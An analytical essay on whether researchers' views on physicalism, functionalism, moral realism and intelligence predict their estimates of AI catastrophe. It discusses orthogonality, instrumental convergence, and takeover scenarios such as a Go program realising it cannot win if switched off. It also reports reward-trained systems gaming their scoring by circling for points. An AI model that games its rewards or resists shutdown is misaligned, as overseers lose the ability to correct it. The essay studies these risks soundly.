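# Do researchers' metaphysical views predict their estimates of AI catastrophe?

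## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether the technology could lead to permanent disaster for humanity, and many of them estimate the probability. A catastrophe estimate, or p(doom) (short for "probability of doom"), is the probability a person gives to AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. The term used to be confined to a small community, but by October 2026 the economist and columnist Harford (2026) was calling it suddenly mainstream in *The problem with P(doom)*.

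*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, begins with the two ends of the range of estimates for AI catastrophe, about 99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy and effectively zero from Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) remarks that in some circles a 30% chance of extinction within five years is not an extreme position. These people mostly read the same papers and can use the same systems, so differences in access to the facts probably explain little of the spread.

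Some of the spread in estimates is only apparent, because people mean different things by "doom". *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) notes that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. Time horizons also differ, from a decade to thousands of years. There is no standard method for producing an estimate, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes each one as a person's subjective assessment of timelines, technical difficulty and governance. Still, differences in wording can hardly explain a range from zero to 99%.

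Philosophy is one possible explanation for the rest. In a conversation recorded in January 2025, Gowers told Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of the view that advanced AI will kill everyone, that an AI would need to have wants in order to want to kill us. He questioned whether AI has any. Gowers now thinks the arguments he relied on then are the sort that people who have thought properly about the subject roll their eyes at. Whether a machine can want anything seems to depend on what wanting is, and no benchmark settles that. If researchers answer such questions differently, that might explain some of the gap between their estimates. The gap might instead come from their forecasts about engineering and politics, their habits of judgment, or the people they spend time with.

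### The metaphysical views

A metaphysical view is a position on what exists, or on what something fundamentally is. The ones that come up most often in arguments about AI concern minds, morality and intelligence.

Physicalism is the view that everything, including the mind, is physical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Physicalism* (2001) explains it with an example from the philosopher David Lewis. A dot-matrix picture can be symmetrical or cluttered, but it consists only of dots and gaps, and its symmetry can't change unless the dots do. Physicalists think that thoughts and feelings relate to the physical world as the symmetry relates to the dots. The traditional rival is dualism, the view that minds, or at least some of their properties, are not physical.

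Functionalism is the view that a state is a particular kind of mental state because of what it does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) compares mental states to mousetraps, since anything that traps or kills mice counts as a mousetrap. In the deliberately simple version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Functionalism* (2004), pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce anxiety, wincing and a desire to be out of that state. On this version, an android with such a state would be in pain, whatever it was made of.

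A person can be a physicalist without being a functionalist, and vice versa, though the two views are easily confused. Some physicalists think each type of mental state is identical to a type of neural state, which seems to rule out pain in anything whose brain is unlike ours. A functionalist can be a dualist, since a non-physical state could in principle play the same role as a physical one. So a survey that covers only physicalism doesn't show what its respondents think about machine minds.

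Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. To a realist, "Nigel has a moral obligation to keep his promise" reports a fact just as "Nyx is a black cat" does (both examples are from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's 2005 entry *Moral Realism*). Non-cognitivists deny that moral claims report facts, and error theorists think they are meant to report facts but never do. The encyclopedia's entry *Moral Anti-Realism* calls the rejection of both positions minimal moral realism. Robust moral realism adds that moral facts are objective. The robust version matters more for AI, because a moral truth that depended on human attitudes would not obviously apply to a machine without them. Robust realism alone doesn't imply anything about what anyone will do. Predicting behavior requires a further view such as motivational internalism, which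 holds that sincerely judging an act to be right brings some motivation to do it.

Researchers agree less about what the possible definitions of intelligence are. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) sets out five established definitions, two of which clearly differ. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, so a program that wins at chess and can also run a company is more intelligent than one that only plays chess. François Chollet defines it as efficiency in turning experience and prior knowledge into new skills. By that measure, a child who learns a game in an afternoon may be more intelligent than a program that plays it better but needed ten million matches to learn.

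Other people doubt that intelligence is a single quantity. Learning, reasoning, language use and creativity may not add up to a total that one system can have more of than another, just as there may be no answer to whether a great composer is smarter than a great lawyer. Others think intelligence comes with values built in. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. A squirrel, for example, gets good at remembering where it buried its nuts. The paper concludes that stories of a superintelligence turning the Earth into paperclips are highly unrealistic.

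That argument is against the orthogonality thesis, the claim that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal. This thesis usually appears alongside instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals tend to seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016) states both concisely. Much of the standard case for worry depends on these two claims. If a very capable system could have almost any goal, and most goals are easier to reach with more resources and no off switch, then a capable system with a badly chosen goal is likely to come into conflict with people.

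### Beliefs about AI, and standards of evidence

People often mistake two other things for metaphysical views. One is a belief about AI systems. Field asked experts to rate the statement "Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives", which is mostly a prediction, though it sounds like philosophy. A functionalist who thinks a machine could have goals might still agree with it, expecting companies to find tools easier to sell. A dualist might disagree with it, expecting software that, for practical purposes, plans and resists interruption without being conscious. If experts who agreed with the statement also tended to give low catastrophe estimates, that would show only that two beliefs about AI are correlated.

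The other is a standard of evidence, meaning how a person weighs base rates (how often comparable things have happened before), multi-step arguments and demonstrations when making a forecast. Two people can agree about minds, morals and the likely course of AI research and still make different forecasts because one of them gives almost no weight to a six-step argument about an event with no precedent. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning, lists "different evidentiary standards" among the sources of disagreement.

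In practice, a single position can fall into more than one category. One position in *Why They Disagree* is that putting a probability on AI doom is invalid speculation, because the scenarios either rely on unknown mechanisms or attribute intentions to systems that cannot have them. The first objection is about evidence, while the second is about AI systems and may or may not rest on a metaphysical view of what an intention is. A researcher who assigns the whole position to one category will misidentify what drives it.

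### Two meanings of "predict"

Whether metaphysical views predict catastrophe estimates can be a statistical or a logical question. The statistical question is whether people who hold a given view tend to give higher or lower estimates. The logical question is whether the view, held consistently, gives a person reason to raise or lower their estimate. The answers can differ, since a view might bear on risk but show no statistical association because hardly anyone has worked out what it implies. A view and an estimate might also be associated without being logically connected, because the same sort of person tends to hold both.

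The usual measure of statistical association is the correlation coefficient, r, a number from -1 to 1. When r is 1, two measurements rise together in a perfect straight line. When it is -1, one falls in a perfect straight line as the other rises, and when it is 0, they have no linear relationship. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one measurement that is statistically accounted for by the other, so an r of 0.3 leaves 91% of the variation unexplained.

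A third factor, called a confounder, can also make two things correlate when neither causes the other. Profession could do this in Field's survey. Respondents rated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), whether some AIs may be moral patients, meaning beings whose welfare matters for their own sake. AI safety researchers averaged 4.29, academics 3.29 and industry staff 3.21. On whether people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, the averages were 1.57, 3.27 and 3.57, respectively. Even if the two answers were unrelated within each profession, pooling the three groups would produce a correlation (r) of about -0.1, because safety researchers have the highest average on the first question and the lowest on the second.

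Selection is a separate problem. Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% answered. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship program in Cambridge. If people with strong opinions on both subjects were more likely to reply, the survey would show a stronger link than exists among AI experts in general. The fellowship might also have taught its members both opinions.

### Where a metaphysical view could enter an estimate

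Breaking a catastrophe estimate into parts helps with the logical question. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, do this by asking how humanity might survive. They describe four routes to survival, any of which could fail, and catastrophe happens only if all four do. They count humanity as not surviving if, over a few thousand years, it goes extinct, its population falls drastically and permanently, or people lose the ability to make meaningful choices. AI systems holding political power would not count by itself.

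The routes in the table are theirs. The metaphysical views beside them are an inference about which routes each view would be relevant to, and the numbers in the last column are illustrative.

| Route | What saves humanity | View that would make it likelier | Chance it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful | Intelligence is not one quantity that can keep growing | 0.9 |
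| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | None directly | 0.9 |
| Alignment | The goals of powerful AI keep it from destroying humanity | Moral realism plus internalism; value-laden intelligence; machines cannot want things | 0.5 |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | None directly | 0.5 |

Each number is the chance that a route fails given that the routes above it have failed already. The catastrophe estimate is their product:

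$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \approx 0.20$$

Suppose a philosophical argument persuades someone that alignment is half as likely to fail as they had thought. That factor falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and their estimate of catastrophe falls from 20% to 10%. This change is real but small compared with the actual disagreements. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting, brought together people skeptical of AI risk and experts worried about it. The groups' median estimates of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 were 0.12% and 20%, a gap of about 167-fold. To move from the higher estimate to the lower one by changing only their view of alignment, a person would have to cut the chance of failure from 0.5 to about 0.003.

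Suppose a view would guarantee successful alignment if it were true. Someone who is 90% sure of that view still has a 5% chance of alignment failure and a 2% catastrophe estimate. To get down to 0.12%, they would have to be about 99.4% sure both that the view is true and that it guarantees safety, and few contested claims in philosophy deserve that much confidence. The estimate has proportionally even less room to rise, because no factor can exceed 1. Someone who becomes certain that alignment will fail goes only from 20% to 40%.

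A metaphysical view may also affect its factor less than it first seems to. Cappelen and colleagues discuss doubt that intelligence is a single quantity as a reason to expect a technical plateau, but they reply that superintelligence may not be necessary for disaster. Millions of roughly human-level AIs in charge of large parts of the economy and of weapons systems could be dangerous enough. Alignment, on the other hand, requires less than its name suggests. AI systems only have to lack the goal of destroying humanity, whether as an end or as a means to something else. A metaphysical view could therefore give a reason to expect alignment without showing that intelligent machines would be moral.

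A single product is also a simplification. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that multiplying the same factors for every scenario obscures differences among the mechanisms. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds two paths together instead:

$$p(\text{doom}) = p_1 p_2 \times \big[\, p_3 + (1 - p_3)\, p_4 \,\big]$$

Here p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives, p₂ that it takes over, p₃ that it is misaligned, and p₄ that an aligned system is not corrigible, meaning that it does not accept correction. If someone sets p₃ to zero on philosophical grounds, a risk of p₁p₂p₄ remains. Deliberate misuse is another path to catastrophe, and being certain that machines cannot want anything does not help a person estimate whether a terrorist group will use one to design a pathogen.

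Large gaps can arise without an extreme view on any one factor, though. Cappelen and colleagues compare a pessimist, who gives each of four routes a 10% chance of working, with a strong optimist, who gives each 90%. Their catastrophe estimates are about 66% and 0.01%, which differ by a factor of 6,561. (The paper describes this as a difference in the chance of survival, but that chance differs only about threefold.) Similarly, a shift of about 3.6-fold in each of the four factors is enough to produce the 167-fold gap. A metaphysical view bears on one or two of these factors, but a standard of evidence, such as a general distrust of long arguments about unprecedented events, can bear on all four, so it can produce the same gap without anyone being nearly certain of anything.

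## Moral realism and whether intelligent machines would act well

Moral realism can affect a catastrophe estimate fairly directly. If some moral claims are simply true, a machine far more intelligent than any human might discover them, as it might discover new physics, and then act on them. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe the idea that smarter systems will also be more moral as an unspoken assumption. The idea has long had critics. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, considered whether an intelligent system might find good behavior useful, keep a benevolent disposition it already had, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They thought none of these was likely to be enough unless designers deliberately arranged for it.

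### From moral facts to safe machines

Spelled out, the argument that realism lowers the risk has four premises:

1. There are objective moral facts.
2. A sufficiently intelligent system would discover them.
3. Knowing them would motivate the system strongly enough to determine what it does.
4. What they require is compatible with human survival.

If all four premises are true, a sufficiently intelligent system would not destroy humanity. Moral realism is only premise 1. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) groups premises 1 to 3 as the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that they are all true. The forum post *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* gives a six-step version of the argument, which concludes that superintelligent agents are likely to be moral. The post omits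 premise 4, but a moral agent is safe for us only if morality favors keeping us alive.

If premise 1 is false, all the system can discover about right and wrong is what people believe, and those beliefs have no more authority over a machine than rules of etiquette do.

People who defend premise 2 often compare morality with mathematics. A system able to take over the world would have to know calculus, and it would hardly believe that a bachelor could be married. Nobody learns such truths by observation, so if general reasoning ability is enough to reach them, it might be enough to reach moral truths too. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because errors in arithmetic eventually lead to contradictions, while caring only about paperclips may never do so. If reasoning mainly makes a set of beliefs more coherent, a system with odd moral starting points could reason flawlessly and end up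 with a consistent but false morality.

Human morality may also be a bad starting point. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, examine what evolutionary debunking arguments mean for AI alignment. These arguments start from the idea that natural selection favored moral beliefs that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, so we would probably hold ours whether or not they were true. Someone who accepts this and expects AI systems to learn morality from human writing has less reason to expect those systems to find the moral facts.

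Even if unlimited intelligence would lead a system to the moral facts, the first systems able to disempower humanity might be far less intelligent than that, as a reader commented under *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*. Humans, for example, have killed each other in large numbers without having settled ethics.

On premise 3, Häggström imagines a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to win at Go. The machine may well work out that killing everyone would violate the Ten Commandments, or would lower the world's total of pleasure minus suffering, but neither fact is about winning at Go. A moral fact would stop the machine only if it motivated the machine in a way that other facts do not, and moral realism alone gives no reason to think it would.

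### The orthogonality thesis and Hume

Most people who reject premise 3 appeal to the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, and Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. His examples of final goals include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and calculating digits of pi forever.

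In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), Armstrong defends a narrower version. He concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. A system that wanted to be much less intelligent wouldn't stay intelligent for long, and a goal that took five planets' worth of material to describe would cripple any system that had it. Setting such cases aside, he claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal.

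Both versions resemble David Hume's view that a belief cannot move anyone to act without a desire. Believing that a bridge is unsafe keeps you off it only because you want to live. If Hume was right, a machine could acquire every true moral belief and not act on any of them. Bostrom welcomes the support of Hume's view, but his argument doesn't depend on it. Even if some beliefs do motivate on their own, a strong enough desire for something else could override them, or a highly intelligent machine might not have those beliefs. A system might also be so alien that nothing inside it works like a human belief or desire.

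The orthogonality thesis does not strictly require anti-realism either. Externalists about moral motivation think a person can sincerely judge an act to be wrong and feel no reluctance to do it. A realist who is also an externalist can accept the thesis in full, and can expect a superintelligent paperclip maximizer to know that killing people is wrong and still be willing to do it.

Bostrom also argues that the thesis could survive even if there were objective moral facts that motivated anyone who fully understood them. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday, and who would therefore choose agony next Tuesday over a twinge on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational, but Bostrom replies that the man need not be unintelligent, since he might plan superbly around it. Similarly, a machine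 might lack whatever faculty is needed to fully understand moral facts and still be extremely good at achieving its goals.

The forum post *The domain of orthogonality* disputes this because self-motivating moral truths would rule out a large share of the possible combinations of intelligence and goals. Who is right seems to depend on whether "intelligence" includes the ability to grasp moral truths. Bostrom's definition excludes that ability, which protects the thesis from the objection but makes it less informative about systems that might acquire moral understanding along with everything else they learn.

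Internalism gives the optimist only limited help. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung explains why using amoralists, people who can discuss ethics expertly but feel no pull to behave well. Psychopaths may be real examples. Strong internalists accept that such people exist but deny that an amoralist who says "killing is wrong" is making a genuine moral judgment. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence could write excellent ethics papers while killing everyone to make paperclips, and a strong internalist would conclude only that it had never sincerely judged killing to be wrong. Strong internalism therefore ensures that moral judgment motivates (though not necessarily strongly enough for premise 3) by making premise 2 harder to satisfy, because the system must now make genuine moral judgments and not just produce correct answers. Many internalists hold a weaker view, on which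 moral judgment motivates people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither.

### What is possible and what is likely

The orthogonality thesis is about which agents could exist, while a catastrophe estimate depends on which ones people are likely to build. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), which Häggström wrote with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy, distinguishes a strong version of the thesis from a weak one. Under the strong version, more or less any pairing of intelligence level and goal is possible in any environment, whereas under the weak version each pairing is possible in at least one environment. We can't infer from either version how often AI companies will end up with a dangerous pairing.

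Yampolskiy gives the 99% estimate at the top of the range, whereas in 2021 Häggström put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next 100 years at around 10%. They agreed enough about orthogonality to write a paper on it together, so most of their disagreement about risk is presumably about something else.

Armstrong does have an argument that bears on likelihood. If every superintelligence converged on the same few goals, then designers who wanted some other goal would fail even if they knew about the convergence and worked to prevent it. He finds this very implausible, and he cites an online commenter who asked how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry. The argument is convincing against the claim that intelligence must bring good goals, but less so against a mere tendency in that direction, because most developers want their systems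 to behave well and would have no reason to prevent it.

### Whether general intelligence includes moral insight

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to how the standard case for existential risk uses the orthogonality thesis. As they reconstruct it, the case combines the thesis with the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They argue that a system able to escape human control would need general intelligence, the broad kind humans have but more of it, while orthogonality is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. If "intelligence" changes meaning between the two claims, the conclusion doesn't follow.

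Müller and Cannon's main example is a vastly improved Go program. To become dangerous, it has to think outside the game and realize, for instance, that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. They ask why it would not also realize that some things are more important than winning at Go. Humans reflect on their goals and sometimes change them, so they argue that a system with greater general intelligence should be able to do the same. To them, any line between the thoughts it can have and those it can't seems arbitrary.

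Häggström replies that the machine can consider all of these thoughts, but that intelligence also involves rejecting false ones, such as the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "better for winning at Go", it is false that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal. A reader may object that "better" also has an objective meaning. Häggström accepts that this is the real issue, so the dispute returns to moral realism and the first three premises.

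A paperclip maximizer considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead would judge the switch by its only standard, the number of paperclips. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it would keep its goal. There are unusual exceptions, such as Häggström's example in which a more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the maximizer adopts preserving ecosystems as its goal, and offers 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. But the general argument assumes that an intelligent machine can have a fixed final goal, which anyone who accepts premises 1 to 3 will deny. Häggström admits to "a bit of circularity" here.

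Defenders of the risk argument could try assuming relativism, on which no goal is better than any other and there is nothing to discover by reflection. Müller and Cannon think this would preserve the orthogonality thesis for general intelligence but leave no way to discuss whether extinction is bad. Häggström calls that a straw man and says his skepticism about moral realism doesn't stop him from arguing about ethics almost every day. He seems right, since an anti-realist can want humanity to survive, give reasons that persuade other people, and estimate the chance of extinction.

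Dung makes a simpler reply to Müller and Cannon: being good at moral reasoning is an ability, while orthogonality concerns goals. A superintelligence might give the best available answers to moral questions without having the goal of following them. Dung supports this with reinforcement learning, in which developers specify a reward and the system learns to maximize it. Systems can become excellent at maximizing all sorts of rewards, including silly ones. Some game-playing systems, for example, have learned to move in circles collecting points instead of playing the game as intended. Dung acknowledges that it is an open question whether the same holds for a system that can handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks. Unlike most of this debate, that question is partly empirical, and tests on AI models might help answer it.

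Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's hypothesis that the capacity to respond properly to evidence and the capacity to respond properly to ethical considerations develop together. Cognitive deficits in psychopaths are some evidence for this. If the hypothesis is true, an amoral superintelligence would still be possible, as the orthogonality thesis holds, but it would be unlikely to arise by default. Dung answers that moral understanding doesn't entail moral motivation. That may be too quick, since Railton is talking about responding to ethical considerations, not only reasoning well about them. If Railton is right, a person has grounds for a lower estimate of AI catastrophe even without accepting moral realism.

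*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* also challenges orthogonality, but without appealing to moral facts. Its argument relies on the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which of countless considerations are relevant to a task. A system with no values to narrow its search would face more possibilities than any physical computer could evaluate. According to the paper, language models avoid this problem because they absorb human values along with knowledge from human text.

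This is a reason to doubt that a language model would come to care only about paperclips. It is a weaker reason to expect good behavior, because values that help a system pick out what is relevant don't have to be good. A con artist, for example, needs an excellent sense of what matters to people. Human values also vary enormously, and Armstrong's list of people who have held them ranges from religious saints to serial killers. According to the paper, the real alignment challenge is getting language models to apply the ethical values they have learned.

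Even if Müller and Cannon are right that the standard argument fails, some risk would remain. They think highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant, perhaps even catastrophic, damage if people design or use it badly.

### When the moral truth is bad for humans

Premise 4 gets less attention than the others, perhaps because people find it hard to imagine that morality could require their own extinction. Häggström discusses a case from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, the right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. A machine that acted on this theory would have strong reason to convert all available matter into "hedonium", whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are surely not that arrangement. As a compromise, Bostrom proposes converting almost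 the entire accessible universe and keeping the Milky Way for humans, but humans could arrange this only if they still controlled what the machine valued.

In *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, Pearce (2019) doubts that a benevolent superintelligence would want "omnivorous killer apes in our current guise" to walk the Earth. Müller and Cannon also think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't endorse that conclusion. They note that acting on it might not involve harming anyone, and that it would be odd to call such an outcome a risk. Dung thinks that if extinction really were morally good, we probably ought not to resist it. Even if that is right, a catastrophe estimate that covers human extinction includes it whether or not it is morally justified. A realist who is confident of premises 1 to 3 and unsure about premise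 4 could therefore consistently give a high estimate without being very worried by it.

Realism can also change what a person counts as a catastrophe. Some definitions include the permanent loss of most of the future's potential value. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, argue that even abundant futures could lose most of that value, because only a narrow range of possible futures comes close to the best. A realist has to allow that a rich and contented civilization might be a moral disaster even if no one in it notices. An anti-realist can judge the same future by human preferences and may find nothing wrong with it.

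Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) considers whether people would bring about a near-best future. If moral realism is true, the correct morality would probably strike most people as weird or even alien. If moral beliefs don't necessarily motivate people, as externalists hold, people might learn the truth and ignore it. If they do, as internalists hold, people might avoid learning the truth so that it can't move them. MacAskill now puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at 5% to 10% of what it could be.

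Even so, the essay does not imply that prospects are better under anti-realism. Forethought considers convergence on the right values less likely if there are no moral facts, because people who reflect from different starting points would have no shared answer to reach. On this account, realism therefore raises an estimate of catastrophe only for someone who would otherwise count a pleasant future as a success.

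### How much the combinations matter

The size of the effect depends on three probabilities. Let f be the chance that alignment fails when metaethics plays no part. Let q be the chance that a powerful system discovers the moral facts and acts on them, and let c be the chance that those facts are compatible with human survival. The chance that alignment fails is then

$$(1 - q)\,f + q\,(1 - c)$$

For an anti-realist, q is zero and the chance that alignment fails is f. In the earlier illustration of four routes to survival, f was 0.5 and the catastrophe estimate was about 20%. A convinced realist might give premise 2 a probability of 0.7 and premise 3 a probability of 0.3 if premise 2 holds, so that q is 0.21. If c is 0.8, the chance that alignment fails is about 0.44, and the catastrophe estimate is about 18%. With these invented numbers, converting completely from anti-realism to realism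 lowers the estimate by about two percentage points. If the person also becomes certain of premise 3, q rises to 0.7 and the estimate falls to about 12%.

Under the formula, a machine that acts on the moral facts lowers the risk only if c is greater than 1 − f, the chance that alignment would have succeeded anyway. Someone who expects ordinary engineering to succeed 95% of the time, and is 80% sure that morality favors human survival, should therefore regard a machine that follows the moral truth as more dangerous than one that doesn't.

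So realism gives a clear reason to lower the estimate only when combined with a form of internalism strong enough to cover machines. That combination may be fairly uncommon. Most metaethicists lean toward realism, but fewer than half lean toward internalism, and Dung thinks that being a realist makes a person more likely to be an externalist. A survey covering only realism would group people who have a reason to lower their estimates with people who have none, and might well show no correlation between realism and lower estimates even if everyone were consistent.

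The table compares each combination with the estimate a person would give if they ignored metaethics.

| Combination | What it implies about a powerful machine | Direction for a consistent estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Realist and internalist | Moral facts would motivate any system that genuinely judged them to be true | Down if morality probably favors human survival; up if it probably doesn't, or if alignment already looked very likely |
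| Realist and externalist | It could know the moral facts and ignore them | No change for extinction; up if "catastrophe" includes lost value that people wouldn't notice |
| Anti-realist and internalist | Its moral judgments would motivate it, but no independent facts would steer those judgments toward human welfare | No change; up for anyone who had been counting on machines to discover morality |
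| Anti-realist and externalist | There are no independent moral facts to find, and its moral judgments need not affect its behavior | No change; up for anyone who had been counting on machines to discover morality |

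## Physicalism, functionalism and theories of intelligence: what they imply for risk

Views about minds and intelligence bear on questions such as whether anyone can build a powerful machine and whether it could want anything. These come before the question of what it would want to do, which is where moral realism is relevant.

### Physicalism and machines that match human thought

If physicalism is true, the brain is a physical system that thinks, and it's hard to see why no other physical system could. Someone who believes that thinking requires a soul has a reason to expect machines to fall short that a physicalist lacks. Physicalism therefore makes a technical plateau, one of the four routes to survival in the earlier illustration, somewhat less likely.

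The size of this effect depends on how many of physicalism's rivals would actually get in a machine's way. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives grounds for thinking that few would, and he has some sympathy for dualism himself. He examines the argument that human-level AI will lead to AI smarter than any human, and then to superintelligence, which he describes as at least as far beyond the smartest human as that person is beyond a mouse. Physicalism mainly affects whether human-level AI arrives in the first place. One of his arguments that it will has three premises:

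1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will eventually be able to emulate it, which means simulating its inner workings closely enough to reproduce roughly how it behaves.
3. Such an emulation would be a human-level AI.

Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts interact according to laws, as the parts of an organ do. A dualist can accept that the brain is a machine in this sense. If consciousness is non-physical and accompanies brain activity without affecting it, an emulation of the brain might lack experience but would behave the same way. Some people think the brain does something no ordinary program can do, and a few have argued for this from Gödel's theorem. Many people who hold this view can still accept that human-level AI is possible, because engineers might build a device that uses whatever process the brain uses.

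The kind of dualism that would lower estimates of catastrophe holds that non-physical parts of the mind change what the brain does, and that nobody can copy or create them. Chalmers sees little evidence for it but doesn't regard the matter as settled. Suppose someone gives it a 10% chance and thinks that, if it's true, AI can never become powerful enough to be dangerous. This lowers the chance that the technical plateau fails from 0.9 to 0.81, and the catastrophe estimate from about 20% to 18%. Even that reduction is probably too large, since a machine could lack some part of human thought and still be better than people at hacking or designing pathogens.

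Chalmers's forecast shows that physicalism is only weakly related to AI timelines. He found the metaphysical objections weak but still wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

Some philosophers reject premise 3. John Searle argued that a program can simulate a mind without having one. In his Chinese room thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols, and his answers convince the people outside that he understands the language. Searle thought a computer running a program would understand no more than the man does. Chalmers disagrees, but he avoids the dispute by defining "intelligence" in terms of behavior for the purposes of his argument. He reasons that machines that produced apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world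 whether or not they understood anything.

Searle's position also shows that someone can accept physicalism and reject functionalism. Searle thought that certain neurobiological processes cause consciousness, and that any other conscious system would need the relevant causal powers. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, he denied thinking that being made of transistors prevented a computer from being conscious. A physicalist can agree with him and deny that running a program could ever give a computer a mind.

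### Whether a non-physical universe would be safer

An essay in the online magazine Phi/AI gives physicalism a much larger role. It responds to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's then-forthcoming book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which predicts that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. According to the essay, this prediction makes sense in a lifeless universe where nothing will save us, and people who work on AI mostly assume such a universe without noticing. It recommends redoing the estimate under other views of reality, such as that God answers prayers, that we live in a simulation whose operators can intervene, or that a conscious universe steers life toward balance. Something might prevent extinction under each of these views, so anyone who finds them plausible should lower their p(doom).

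The essay also argues that metaphysics shapes what people build. A materialist trying to create a conscious AI would focus on computing power and algorithms, while a dualist might look for a way to connect silicon to something non-physical. Both examples are hypothetical, and the essay names no AI company whose designs or safeguards depend on such a view.

A reader on LessWrong objected that a higher power might want humanity gone, and counted two extinctions or near-extinctions in the Bible and more in Norse and Greek mythology. The author conceded that the argument assumes no plausible reality is more dangerous than physicalism, but thought that few of the leading candidates are. Even a small chance of a more dangerous reality would matter. If someone's estimate is 20% if nobody intervenes, a 10% credence in a power that would certainly prevent extinction lowers it to 18%. Adding a 2.5%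 credence in a power that would certainly use AI to cause extinction raises it back to 20%, because a low estimate has more room to rise than to fall.

The same reader asked how a non-physical origin of consciousness would help if someone asked an unconscious AI to design and build a system without knowing that it would sterilize the biosphere. The author replied that the essay never claimed the risk would disappear, only that possible intervention makes it smaller. That seems to concede the main point, because all the protection comes from a hypothetical protector, and rejecting physicalism doesn't imply that one exists. A dualist need not believe in any such being, and a physicalist can believe that we live in a simulation run by physical creatures who would step in.

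### Functionalism and what counts as a catastrophe

Functionalism matters for AI mainly because it bears on whether a machine could be conscious. The most often discussed version is computational functionalism, which *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk* (VanRullen, 2025) defines as the hypothesis that implementing a certain kind of computation is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. Consciousness here means phenomenal consciousness, or what an experience feels like to whoever is having it.

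Accepting functionalism doesn't settle whether a particular AI is conscious, because functionalists disagree about which computation matters. Global workspace theory requires a system to broadcast selected information throughout itself, while higher-order theories require thoughts about one's own mental states. Experts also don't always agree on what a theory of consciousness implies. VanRullen lists integrated information theory among the views that rule out consciousness in neural networks running on conventional hardware, but the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *AI and Consciousness* (2026), interprets the same theory as implying that some current AI systems are slightly conscious.

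A conscious AI could well be a moral patient. In *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025), Patrick Butlin and Theodoros Lappas give a simple argument that beings that can suffer are moral patients, because suffering is against their interests and we owe it to them to reduce it where we can. A functionalist may therefore regard some futures as catastrophes that other people would not. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) discusses the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's call for a global moratorium, until at least 2050, on research that risks creating artificial consciousness, because it could lead to vast artificial suffering.

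Humanity might survive and prosper by running billions of miserable AI workers. This future is not a catastrophe if the term covers only human extinction and the loss of human control, whatever one thinks about machine minds. But if the term covers any similarly permanent disaster, a functionalist has a reason to include this future and raise the estimate.

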